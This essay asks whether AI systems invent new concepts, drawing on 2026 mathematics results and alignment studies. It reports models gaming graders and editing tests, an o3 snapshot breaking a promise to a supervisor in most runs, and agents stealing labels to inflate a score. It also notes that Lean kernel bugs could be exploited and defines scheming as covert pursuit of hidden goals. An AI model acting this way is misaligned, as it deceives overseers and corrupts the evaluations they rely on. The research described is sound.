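In an essay published in 2000, the mathematician Timothy Gowers distinguished mathematicians who mainly want to solve problems from those who mainly want to build theories. The history of equations shows how the two activities are connected. For centuries people looked for a formula that would solve every fifth-degree equation using arithmetic and roots, as the school formula does for quadratics. In 1824 Niels Abel settled their question by proving that no such formula exists. Around 1830 Évariste Galois worked out which equations can be solved this way by attaching to each one a set of ways to rearrange its solutions, which he called a group. Later mathematicians studied groups on their own and asked what kinds exist, a question nobody could have asked before Galois.

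On the scale used here, proving or disproving a stated conjecture, as Abel did, is level 0 no matter how hard it is, because someone else had already made the claim. A construction defined from existing terms is level 2, and a theory that gives mathematicians new questions is level 4.

Solving a famous problem may therefore require no new concept. The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that move points according to polynomial formulas. It held that if such a map stretches volume by the same non-zero factor everywhere, another polynomial map can undo it. Anthropic's model found a counterexample in three dimensions. Its factor is −2 everywhere (the minus sign means that the map also mirrors space), but it sends several points to the same place, so no map can undo it. According to Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*, the formula fits into a single post on X.

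Other results provide the first example of something mathematicians had already defined. Yuen (2026) welcomed a "simple, easy-to-describe non-sofic group" in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*. A non-sofic group is one that finite rearrangements cannot approximate, and mathematicians had been asking for over 20 years whether any exists. NEWSru.co.il's *OpenAI заявила об опровержении четырехмерного аналога гипотезы Пуанкаре с помощью ИИ* (2026) reports that OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture in December 2026. The disproof means that there is a four-dimensional space that matches the sphere if creases are allowed but not if everything must be smooth. John Milnor found the first spaces like this in 1956, in seven dimensions, so the concept predates OpenAI's result.

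### Unit distances and number fields

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In a square grid with unit spacing, each point has four neighbours at distance 1, which gives about 2n pairs. One can get more by shrinking the grid so that a longer step becomes the unit. A step of length √m goes a squares across and b squares up, where a² + b² = m. There are 8 such steps when m is 5, 16 when m is 65 and 32 when m is 1,105. With the best choice of m, the number of pairs grows at least as fast as

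n^(1 + c/log log n)

where c is a constant. The second term in the exponent shrinks towards 0 as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could keep the exponent above 1 by a fixed amount.

The number of steps doubles each time because each suitable prime splits into two factors in the Gaussian integers, the numbers a + bi where a and b are integers and i is the square root of −1. For example, 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i). Either factor can be chosen for each suitable prime in m, and each combination of choices gives different steps of the right length. But each new prime is larger than the last, so m grows quickly, and the grid has to grow with it.

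OpenAI's model used larger number systems called number fields, formed by adding solutions of polynomial equations to the ordinary fractions. In a large number field, even one small prime can split into many pairs of factors, which gives many choices. But the numbers in larger fields are usually spread more thinly. The model kept this thinning under control by using an infinite sequence of ever larger fields, each containing the last, which *OpenAI Disproves the Unit Distance Conjecture* describes as an infinite unramified tower of totally real number fields. Turning the numbers into points in the plane gives sets of n points with more than n^1.014 unit distances.

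Number theorists have known since the 1960s that infinite towers of this kind exist, but using them to place points in a plane was new. OpenAI reports that outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper explaining it. Experts called the method "clever" and "elegant", according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*. According to Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026), Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto wrote that it was the first autonomously produced AI result he found exciting in itself. Sendhil Mullainathan, who had helped test whether a network could find Newton's law of gravity, saw small new abstractions built on existing ideas. His description seems right, and it puts the construction at level 2.

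Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that mathematicians substantially improved the result within weeks. A mathematician quoted by The Decoder expected many algebraic number theorists to look closely at other open problems in discrete geometry, because number-theoretic constructions had more to offer there than anyone had suspected. A footnote in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* lists a paper by Bloom, Sawin, Schildkraut and Zhelezov as subsequent research. The paper disproves a form of the sum-product conjecture, which also goes back to Erdős and says roughly that a set of numbers cannot have both few different sums and few different products. If the paper uses the same number fields, it would be good evidence that the construction is useful beyond the original problem.

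### A strange code for unique games

The Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, is about a colouring puzzle. The goal is to give each of many points one of k colours. Each rule links two points, so that the colour of one determines the colour of the other. If some colouring satisfies every rule, it is easy to find by picking a colour for one point, following the rules to the others, and trying a different colour for the first point if there is a contradiction.

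Khot conjectured that the puzzle becomes very hard when even a few rules must be broken. Under the conjecture, for any small number ε, there is a number of colours k for which it is NP-hard to distinguish puzzles where some colouring satisfies at least 1 − ε of the rules from puzzles where every colouring satisfies at most ε of them. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse* that the conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, it is NP-hard to do even slightly better than a standard method of approximation.

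Researchers usually prove that a problem is hard by translating a known hard problem into it. They often write each colour in a very repetitive code, so that reading a few entries is enough to catch most cheating. In a standard choice, the long code, one lists every string of k bits and records one bit from each. For colour 1 it is the first bit, for colour 2 the second, and so on. This is the long code for three colours:

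| Colour | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A noise test can check a code by picking a random string, flipping each of its bits with a small probability, and comparing the entries for the two strings. If the probability is 1%, the entries for a real colour differ 1% of the time, because they depend on only one bit. A fake code might instead record the more common value in each string. With many colours, its entries would differ about 6% of the time, so the test can distinguish the two. But the long code needs 2^k entries for k colours, and researchers have also tried a "short code" that keeps only some of them.

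In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof of the conjecture that uses neither code. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for years, described its main component in a message to her husband, Aaronson, as a "completely new bizarre code with a noise test". She added that the construction was recursive, meaning it is built from smaller copies of itself. The noise test is familiar, so the model seems to have kept part of the usual strategy and invented a new code to make it work.

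This code is the best candidate so far for a new definition by an AI system. It is still level 2, but unlike the Virtual Lab's weighted score for nanobodies, it changed what anyone could establish. People had tried to prove the conjecture for 24 years without it. The code may turn out to be unnecessary, though. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof, Researchers Raced* (2026) reports that Moshkovitz thought there might also be a proof using the "half space code", which she considers natural, and that three computer scientists published their own milestone result just before the AI proof appeared.

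Other researchers will find the code hard to reuse as presented. Moshkovitz had to ask Astra, one of OpenAI's models, how often the test accepts honest and dishonest codes, and Astra assembled the answer from claims throughout the paper. Someone who wanted colleagues to adopt a new code would normally state both rates at the start. Aaronson wrote on 7 October, the day after the release, that it seemed almost nobody had understood any of the proofs yet, so it was too early to look for uses elsewhere. The paper also proves the main applications of the conjecture without using the conjecture, which gives people less reason to study it for those applications.

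### Polytopes with long paths

Linear programming means finding the best option within a set of limits, such as the cheapest diet with enough of every nutrient. The options form a polytope, a shape with flat sides in any number of dimensions, and the best option is at one of its corners. The simplex method searches for that corner by moving from corner to corner along the edges.

The diameter of a polytope is the number of edges on the shortest path between the two corners that are furthest apart. In 1957 Warren Hirsch suggested that a polytope with n sides in d dimensions has a diameter of at most n − d. For example, a cube has 6 sides in 3 dimensions, and its opposite corners are 3 edges apart. In 2010 Francisco Santos found a counterexample with a diameter of 1.05(n − d). Mathematicians then asked whether some polynomial in n and d always limits the diameter, which became the polynomial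 Hirsch conjecture.

Kalai (2026) reports in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* that OpenAI released a disproof of the conjecture on 24 November 2026. Kalai had led a public collaboration on the conjecture in 2010. The same release settled a problem he had posed for another collaboration, about a pattern in collections of sets called a sunflower.

The disproof also rules out a weaker version of the conjecture. The ordinary conjecture allows moves only along edges, while the weaker version allows a move between any two corners on the same face of some chosen dimension. On a cube, moving across square faces reaches the opposite corner in two moves instead of three. Even with such shortcuts, some shortest paths in the new polytopes are longer than any polynomial, and this remains true if the dimension of the faces grows slowly with n. Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch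 conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, calls this result remarkably strong.

The graph with shortcuts is a level 2 definition that the conjecture did not contain. If the choice to prove this stronger version came from the model, then the model helped formulate the problem as well as solve it. But *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI has not disclosed what it asked the model to do or how much its researchers steered the result.

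Huiberts, who works on the theory of the simplex method, thinks the disproof has little practical relevance. She reports that, according to an AI, the smallest of the new polytopes has dimension 10^(10^19). More importantly, she thinks the walk along exact edges grossly oversimplifies what real programs do. For instance, programmers change the limits slightly before they start, and she and her colleagues had already proved that simplex methods with such changes run in polynomial time. Together with the disproof, this proves that the changes speed the method up.

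People arguably made the more useful conceptual change here by revising what counts as a simplex method. The model answered a question about the older idea of the method. At the end of November, experts were only beginning to study the new polytopes, and Kalai mentions that Jesús De Loera was planning an online seminar on them.

### Old ideas in the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is about how regularly the prime numbers are spread. If each whole number x above 1 had an independent 1/ln(x) chance of being prime, there would be about 78,627 primes up to a million. The actual number is 78,498. The hypothesis implies that when the number of primes up to any n is estimated this way, the error is never much more than √n. Formally, the conjecture is that certain zeros of the zeta function all lie on one line in the plane, called the critical line.

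In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, which says that the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function are at most 3/8 away from the critical line. Number theorists have studied the proof closely. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), it introduced no new concepts but relied on hidden connections between old ones. Many people had expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis to need new concepts. Alexander Dunn, whose techniques the proof partly relied on, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas".

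In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude proved the full hypothesis. Alpöge describes the argument as a descendant of Sergei Stepanov's argument for function fields, where polynomials take the place of whole numbers. Stepanov counted the solutions of an equation by constructing another polynomial that is zero several times over at each of them. The number of times is called the multiplicity. Multiplicity ten means that the polynomial and its first nine derivatives are all zero at that point. If a polynomial of degree 100 has multiplicity ten at every solution, there can be at most ten solutions. Whole numbers have no derivatives, so it was unclear what could replace multiplicity.

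Claude suggested using theta lifts, an established way to turn one highly symmetrical function into another with different symmetries. To study the primes up to X, it proposed a chain of about √X lifts, each playing the role of one more multiplicity. Alpöge expected this one idea to astonish other mathematicians.

*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* explains how the rest of the proof goes:

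1. The chains of lifts, with other tools from number theory, put a ceiling on a sum that measures how far the primes depart from their expected pattern. For any small ε, the sum stays below x^(1/2 + 9ε) throughout certain ranges of x, which start as late as one likes.
2. A zero to the right of the critical line would eventually push the sum above such a ceiling, so there is no zero there.
3. The zeros are symmetrical about the line, so there is none to the left either.

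*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) locates the difficulty in the first step, where Claude's chain is used. The chain's parts are old, but it gives whole numbers something that behaves like multiplicity, so it is at least a level 2 construction. If mathematicians come to treat this as a kind of multiplicity, then they, rather than Claude, will have made a level 3 change by extending the old term to something new.

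Alpöge says he had the idea of combining two approaches that worked in a simpler setting and guided Claude to the right setting for the real problem, after which Claude far outpaced him. He also recognised one of the arguments OpenAI had released as Stepanov's method without multiplicity. This AI result helped lead to another proof, but a person made the connection by identifying the older method behind it and the multiplicity it lacked.

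Experts' judgements of the proof's novelty are still provisional. Zador writes in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that, as far as mathematicians can tell, it needed no new kind of mathematics. He recalls Terence Tao saying in March that such a problem would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas. The proof may well have made such a connection. However, McBurnett (2026) reports in *After the heroes* that Kevin Buzzard said in November, "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

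Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean, without a paper to explain it. He first said a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, but later admitted that this figure was a joke and the real one was about 60,000 (Landymore, 2026, *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, cut the Lean code to about 76,000 lines within five days. Rubinstein's 265-page guide (2026), *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, is unfinished and reduces the main inequality to thirteen hypotheses it does not prove. Until people can follow the first step in full, they will find it hard to use the chains for anything else.

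### Record elliptic curves from a 2006 technique

AI systems have also made progress in mathematics without a new construction. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as y² = x³ − 2. One rational solution, meaning that x and y are whole numbers or fractions, is x = 3, y = 5, since 25 = 27 − 2. The tangent at that point meets the curve again at x = 1.29, y = 0.383, which is another rational solution. Repeating such steps gives infinitely many more. The rank of a curve is the number of independent starting points needed to produce all its rational solutions in this way, apart from a finite number of exceptions. This curve has rank 1.

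Between August and November 2026, AI-assisted searches raised the highest known rank of an elliptic curve from at least 29 to at least 32. The searches used a technique that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006 (*Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits*, Quanta Magazine, November 2026). Nobody yet knows whether ranks have an upper limit, and a record-breaking curve shows only that any limit must be at least as high as its own rank. The new curves are level 1 results, and a person supplied the idea that made them possible.

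In the other cases, the models had no adequate existing technique. The lack of one is a better sign of creativity than the fame of the problem. But the rank searches don't show that the models were incapable of a new idea about ranks, because the people who ran them were trying to break a record and had a good method for it.

### What a proof checker verifies

Rubinstein ran all 175,187 files of the original Riemann proof through Lean's kernel, the small program that checks each step of a proof. He also had a second kernel, written independently by others, check everything the main theorems depend on, and confirmed that the theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms.

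Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that past bugs in the kernel of the proof checker Lean allowed people to prove that 0 = 1, and that an AI with enough motivation could almost certainly exploit such bugs. But when he wrote, nobody had needed to retract an AI result that had a Lean certificate, while people had retracted several that lacked one. Huiberts accepted the disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture because of its certificate, without looking at the proof.

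A person still has to check that the formal statement matches the intended one. Rubinstein therefore published the five final theorems exactly as they appear in Lean and explained why they amount to the Riemann hypothesis and its generalisation. If someone had defined the zeta function wrongly, Lean would have checked a proof about a different function without detecting the error.

Lean also cannot assess whether a definition is worth having. Some mathematicians counted 1 as a prime number until the early 20th century. Under that definition, 6 can be written as a product of primes as either 2 × 3 or 1 × 2 × 3, so prime factorization is no longer unique. Adding "apart from factors of 1" repairs the theorem. Lean would accept either definition, along with every correct theorem about it. Mathematicians excluded 1 because the exception was repeatedly inconvenient, which is a level 3 change that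 no proof checker could have prompted.

Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede go further and argue that a proof must be something people can share and learn from. By that standard, they write in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the Riemann hypothesis would remain unproved. This seems too strict, because after so many checks there is no serious doubt that the theorem is true. Their demand is more reasonable for concepts, since people can hardly adopt a definition they do not understand. McBurnett recounts that Tao similarly wants mathematicians to put more effort into giving each result "its right proof rather than its first proof". Finding the right proof often involves finding better definitions, and people will probably do much of that work with AI systems.

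### Who chose the questions

People had posed all the conjectures described here and usually decided which ones the models should attempt. OpenAI released the prompt behind one of its proofs. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told Scientific American that most of the prompt was aimed at getting the model to put in enough effort. The prompt included an instruction to share the work among as many as 64 agents. Alpöge praises the people at OpenAI for their good taste in choosing problems and says he benefited from it.

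There are a few signs of AI systems choosing their own questions. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that algorithms sometimes formulate a conjecture, prove it and verify the proof with minimal human involvement. That is more than answering a given question, but the program AM was already making conjectures in the 1970s, including the one about prime factors. Most conjectures a machine could state would not matter to anyone, whether true or false. A system would show that it can choose questions well if mathematicians took up some of its questions because they found them interesting, but none of the famous results of 2026 began that way.

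In mathematics, models have invented useful constructions when people had fixed a goal and could reliably check whether the models had reached it. The goal tested the constructions indirectly. No one used Lean to judge whether the code for unique games was a good definition, but the model needed some such object to finish the proof, and the proof passed Lean's check. Outside mathematics, a system that designs molecules could plausibly invent useful quantities in the same way, as long as a simulator or a fast experiment measures the right thing.

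The indirect test is weaker when feedback is slow, as it is for new materials, or when the goal is flawed. Alignment researchers often have neither an agreed statement to prove nor a checker. Even in mathematics, a system that made great progress on the polynomial Hirsch conjecture would have received no signal that real simplex programs do not follow the exact edges of a polytope.

Mathematicians could test the new definitions more directly by counting the later theorems that use them, excluding those the models introduced the definitions to prove. Anyone could do this for unique games or the chains of theta lifts if the maintainers of Mathlib, Lean's shared library, added the code for them.

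## What refining an alignment concept would ask of an AI system

Alignment researchers rarely have the fixed goals and proof checkers that AI systems had in mathematics, but they often change their terms. We can therefore trace a recent change, such as the move from "reward hacking" to "reward-seeking", and ask which steps an AI system would have had to take to make it.

### From reward hacking to reward-seeking

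Developers train many language models by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, an automatic grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Reward hacking means exploiting how attempts are scored instead of doing the task. In 2016 OpenAI described a program that played the boat-racing game CoastRunners by circling and hitting targets, because this earned more points than finishing the race. More recently, language models have edited the tests that check their code.

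"Reward hacking" describes a model's behavior but not its cause. A model that skips difficult tests may have learned a narrow habit, or it may work out what the grader checks and do whatever scores well. Models of these two kinds could cheat equally often and still behave very differently once the grader changes. The second kind can also go unnoticed, because it behaves as intended as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

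The philosopher Joe Carlsmith and others had already written about models that aim at reward itself. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, broadened the existing term "reward-seeking". Earlier writers mostly meant reward during training, but these researchers also count a test's scorer or a monitor that watches a deployed model as a grader. Under this broader definition, a model that behaves well only because it suspects a test is a reward-seeker. The CoastRunners program is not one, because it had no internal representation of a grader.

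Højmark and colleagues also measured reward-seeking in a new way, by how much a model's behaviour changes when its beliefs about the grader change. Reward-seeking can also show up in the reasoning that models write before they answer, and two versions of OpenAI's o3 discussed graders there in 30–32% of runs on tests designed to reveal this. But a model can act on a belief without writing it down, and what it writes often doesn't explain what it does. Both the broader coverage and the new measure are level 3 changes.

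### Giving a model false beliefs about its grader

The easiest way to change what a model believes about its grader is to put the new belief in the prompt. Some models recognised such prompts as tests. One chose what users wanted, and its stated reason was that graders would reward this choice. An obedient model would have given the same answer, so the answer alone could not distinguish the two.

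The researchers therefore trained models on invented documents, such as memos, news articles and style guides, written as though a false claim were true. For example, about 4,600 documents might describe OpenAI's grader as rewarding double quotation marks in code. Python treats single and double quotation marks alike, so the model has little other reason to choose one. The documents describe only what the grader rewards, not how models behave, because the model could otherwise simply imitate that behaviour.

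To check this measure, the researchers needed models whose aims they already knew, much as people needed fixed points to check thermometers. They trained three versions of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership.

The measure failed this check because each version changed its coding style by about the same amount whichever authority the documents described. For example, the version trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that European Union law favored a certain way of writing lists. It concluded in its written reasoning that the leadership must support the law, so it wrote lists that way. A model whose goal is to please users could similarly infer that users want whatever the grader rewards.

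Højmark and colleagues solved this problem by setting two authorities against each other. One copy of a model learns that the grader wants double quotation marks and users want single ones, and another copy learns the reverse. If R is the share of programs with double quotation marks, the gap between the copies is

Δ = logit R(grader wants double) − logit R(grader wants single)

where logit R = ln(R / (1 − R)). A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. The logarithm gives small changes near 0% and 100% their proper weight. A rise from 98% to 99%, which halves the exceptions, adds 0.70 to the gap, while a rise from 50% to 60% adds only 0.41.

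On short programming tasks, the new measure correctly identified whom each of the three versions aimed to please. This was a round of epistemic iteration, because the researchers used the results of an imperfect measure to correct it.

### What the versions of o3 did

The researchers then applied the measure to four snapshots of o3 that OpenAI had saved during one reinforcement learning run without safety training. The gap in the grader's favour, averaged over 14 coding tests, grew as training went on. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the gap changed comparatively little, so the model had not simply become more responsive to authorities in general.

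They also tested honesty. In one task, the model needs a restricted tool to finish a program, and can get access only by promising a supervisor never to use the tool. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Snapshot | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
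| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from about 0.7 to 4.2 on the logarithmic scale. The late snapshot was usually honest when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, so a test that measured only honesty could have made it look more trustworthy than the early snapshot.

The safety organisation Redwood Research supplied two models that had learned to edit test files during reinforcement learning on coding tasks. Højmark and colleagues compared how these models and the original models chose between two ways of writing lists. The average difference in the grader's favour was 86 percentage points for the reward-hacking version of gpt-oss-120b and 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, the figures were 15 and 2.

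The documents never mentioned editing tests, so learning to cheat seems to have made the models more responsive to the grader even on harmless matters of style. The term "reward hacking" alone cannot describe this result, because neither way of writing a list is cheating. The broader concept therefore passes the test, since it lets people state something new. However, the evidence that reinforcement learning increases reward-seeking over time comes from one training run, and most of the tasks were short and simple.

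### Results that would force another redefinition

In one result that already fits badly, the version of gpt-oss-120b trained to please users slightly favoured the grader on three of the four coding tests. The researchers attribute this to the version rather than the measure, because the original model already leaned towards the grader and the training to please users had not worked very well. This is plausible, since the gap in the grader's favour shrank when they used more varied training data during development. But the planet Vulcan was also a plausible explanation of Mercury's orbit, and it turned out not to exist. If a version that clearly served users in every other test still appeared to follow the grader, researchers would have to change the measure.

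Another anomaly would be two models with the same gap that behaved differently once nobody was grading them. One might value the grader's approval for its own sake, while the other might seek approval only to avoid modification and would stop once that risk had passed. Højmark and colleagues describe both kinds of model, but their definition deliberately treats them alike. If the difference turned out to predict which models are dangerous, researchers would need a separate measure for each kind.

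The most serious anomaly would be a model that does not distinguish between graders, users and developers. Suppose it distinguishes only between checks that can change it and checks that can't. Documents about "the grader" might then have no clear effect, and a gap of zero would not mean that the model was indifferent to oversight. Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that a lot of reinforcement learning could give models categories that ordinary documents express badly. A researcher would first have to realise that the question was wrong, which is closer to level 4.

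People have already proposed another revision. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that researchers defined the category of reward-seekers too carelessly. A classic reward-seeker wants a high reward for its current task, but similar motivations may be at least as plausible and carry different risks. Redwood therefore proposes the wider category of "fitness-seekers".

The table lists the steps in this history.

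| Step | Who took it | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Define a model that aims at reward itself | Carlsmith and others | 2 |
| Extend the term to tests and monitors | Højmark and colleagues | 3 |
| Measure it by changing a model's beliefs | Højmark and colleagues | 3 |
| Check the measure on models with known aims | Højmark and colleagues | 0 |
| Set two authorities against each other | Højmark and colleagues | 3, a correction to the measure |
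| Write the invented documents | A language model, from descriptions that people wrote | 0 |
| Claim that reinforcement learning made o3 more reward-seeking | Højmark and colleagues | 1 |
| Widen the category to fitness-seekers | Redwood Research | 3 |

The paper's list of contributions credits Alexander Meinke of Apollo Research with the idea for the research and names only people. Such a list might omit a suggestion from an AI assistant, so it is good but not conclusive evidence that people took all the conceptual steps.

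### Why conceptual work lacks a quick check

Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), sorts research by how people can evaluate it. In what he calls "number-go-up" work, they only have to check whether a score improved. In normal science, they ask vaguer questions, such as whether an experiment was informative, but further experiments or mathematics help settle disagreements. In conceptual research, they mostly have to think and argue, and they don't see the right answer afterwards.

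Alignment research includes all three. How often a model flatters users is a score that developers can lower. Jan Betley and colleagues showed in 2025 that training models to write insecure code made them misbehave in unrelated ways, and others can test explanations of this result with more experiments. Carlsmith counts proposals for supervising future AI systems, definitions of agency and overall arguments that a system is safe as conceptual research when nobody can yet test them.

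Conceptual research can't be checked quickly because the relevant events may not have happened yet, or because people disagree about what would settle the question. Carlsmith points to philosophy, where disagreements last much longer than in the experimental sciences. Philosophers often agree on which work is good, and he thinks this could help people train AI systems to do such work. But he considers this agreement too weak to rely on comfortably.

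The word "scheming" is a small example of the difficulty. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) counts an agent as scheming if it covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective. According to a footnote in the paper, other common definitions, including one Carlsmith gave in 2023, cover only agents that behave well in training. Researchers can run an experiment to count the agents that fit each definition, but the counts won't show which definition to use. To choose one, they would have to decide what they need the word for, such as predicting which agents will evade a monitor.

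Carlsmith's division does not match the levels of change. He would not count Einstein's work on relativity as conceptual research, despite its new concepts, because physicists could check it with mathematics and experiments. The study of reward-seeking is also empirical in his sense, although it redefined a term. Conversely, someone can write a long argument that a system is safe without changing any concepts. So an AI system limited to empirical alignment research might still need to revise concepts.

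Conceptual work can also become empirical. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed supervising AI systems by having two of them debate in front of a human judge. Nobody could test the proposal properly with the models of the time, but researchers can now measure whether debate helps judges find the right answer. Work on reward-seeking also became more empirical when Højmark and colleagues found a way to measure it. Carlsmith wants AI systems to do much more of this empirical work first, partly to find better ways of evaluating conceptual work.

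### Automated researchers with a fixed score

Anthropic has tried automating alignment research whose results can be scored. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model's labels. This setup imitates a future in which people must supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The weak model had about 0.5 billion parameters and the strong one 4 billion. In the main task, the models had to judge which of two chatbot answers people would prefer.

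The measure of success was the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

PGR = (result − weak model's score) / (ceiling − weak model's score)

The ceiling is the strong model's score after training on the correct labels. If the weak model scores 60% and the ceiling is 80%, a method that gets the strong model to 75% has a PGR of 0.75.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, working 800 hours in total at a cost of about $18,000. The researchers did not give them a fixed workflow, and the agents proposed methods, ran experiments, analysed the results and shared their findings on a forum.

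The comparison favours the agents, because they could submit predictions for the test data as often as they liked and see the score each time. Testing their methods elsewhere is a fairer check. Their best method also worked on mathematics and coding, while another worked on mathematics but not on coding. When the researchers tried a third method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, it improved the result by half a point, which could have been due to chance.

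People had chosen the problem, the models, the data and PGR. They also gave each agent a different, loosely described starting direction. Without these directions, the agents soon converged on a few approaches, such as training a model on its own answers, and ended with lower scores.

Some of the agents' methods define new quantities. One method, "overlap density", scores each training example by how well its label fits the strong model's internal representation of the data, using four signals such as whether similar examples have the same label. Wen and colleagues call this method alien, but Changho Shin and colleagues had already used the name in 2024 for a related property of training data in work on the same problem. The agents' formula is nominally a level 2 concept, and most of what they produced was level 1.

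The agents' cheating reveals more about concepts. To steal a correct label, an agent changed only one prediction and checked whether its PGR rose. In the mathematics task, agents noticed that the most common answer to a problem was often right, so they could score well without learning anything from the weak model.

In both cases the agents had found a way to raise PGR without improving supervision. A researcher who wanted to understand supervision would have treated this as an anomaly and proposed a better measure. The agents used it to raise their scores, as they had been asked to do, while people tried to patch the tests and recommended checking methods on completely new data. Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from generating and testing ideas to designing evaluations.

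### Ten failures defined by benchmarks

In August 2026 Anthropic extended this approach to ten kinds of alignment failure, including deception, privacy violations and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Existing benchmarks, typically three to five for each kind, defined the failures. Claude searched the literature, proposed training methods and tested them, and a monitoring agent rejected methods that broke the rules.

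Claude closed 26% to 96% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one, depending on the failure. For deception, it closed an average of 85%, compared with 20% for proposals from six experienced safety researchers. Claude's best method beat the best human proposal by only 20%. The researchers had up to eight hours and could not revise their proposals after seeing results, whereas Claude made more than 150 attempts in one run.

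The methods also reduced misbehaviour on benchmarks Claude had not seen and in simulated conversations, which suggests Claude did more than exploit particular questions. In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked for 60 hours on an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for Anthropic's own alignment training.

Claude mostly refined known techniques. On sycophancy, 98% of its proposals were to train the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, a method researchers had already published. This was sensible because the method worked and the scoring was fixed. But Claude had no reason to ask whether the benchmarks covered everything "sycophancy" should mean, or whether agreeing with a user's false belief and praising a user's bad poem have the same cause. Anthropic acknowledges that some failures may be too rare or too recent for anyone to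 have built a benchmark.

### Choosing experiments is a different skill

An AI system that revises concepts would need to know which experiments are worth running, so that it notices when a concept fails. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this skill separately from programming. The model under test read a description of an AI research problem, proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a fixed agent running Claude Opus 4.8 wrote and ran the code. The eight problems included choosing training data and making a model resist harmful requests, and each run could use one Nvidia H100 processor for up to 40 hours.

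Twenty-four recruited experts did the same job with the same coding agent, with at least two on each problem. The best expert on each problem was the baseline for the models. A model that needed 20 hours of computing to reach a score that took the expert 40 hours was twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient on average (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). A run with Opus 5.5 cost about $282, compared with $9,123 for a run with an expert.

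This is strong evidence that models can choose useful experiments, but people had already chosen the problem and the score. Jaffe and Sherburn say that the benchmark does not measure the ability to pick problems worth solving. A model could very efficiently reduce the score for "deception" without ever discovering that it combines two different things.

They also looked for new ideas in 540 final submissions from 18 models. A language model sorted the submissions into four classes: tuned versions of existing methods, combinations of existing methods, methods with a modified part, and methods with an invented part. It found no invented parts in these submissions or in roughly 1,600 other experiments from the most efficient runs. The experts' submissions had none either; 20% were tuned versions, 72% were combinations and 8% had a modified part. The tasks probably did not require invention,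 so the result doesn't show that the models were less inventive than the experts.

The experts were better at judging whether a result was meaningful. The strongest ones first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, then ignored improvements smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. This would make it harder to revise concepts, because a researcher has to tell an anomaly from noise before changing a definition.

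In a variation on four of the problems, the researchers did not tell the models how their work would be scored. Both models, Claude Opus 5.0 and 4.5, built their own evaluation data in almost every run. Opus 5.0 often used public data similar to what it predicted the hidden test would contain. Its efficiency fell from 1.12 times the expert's to 0.54 times. However, four problems are too few to establish the size of the drop, and the experts had known how their work would be scored.

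This comes closer to framing a problem, because the models had to decide for themselves how to measure progress, but they were still trying to guess a correct measure that already existed. Højmark and colleagues had no hidden answer to match when they redefined reward-seeking, so they had to argue for their measure and test it on models with known aims.

### Benchmarks for conceptual reasoning

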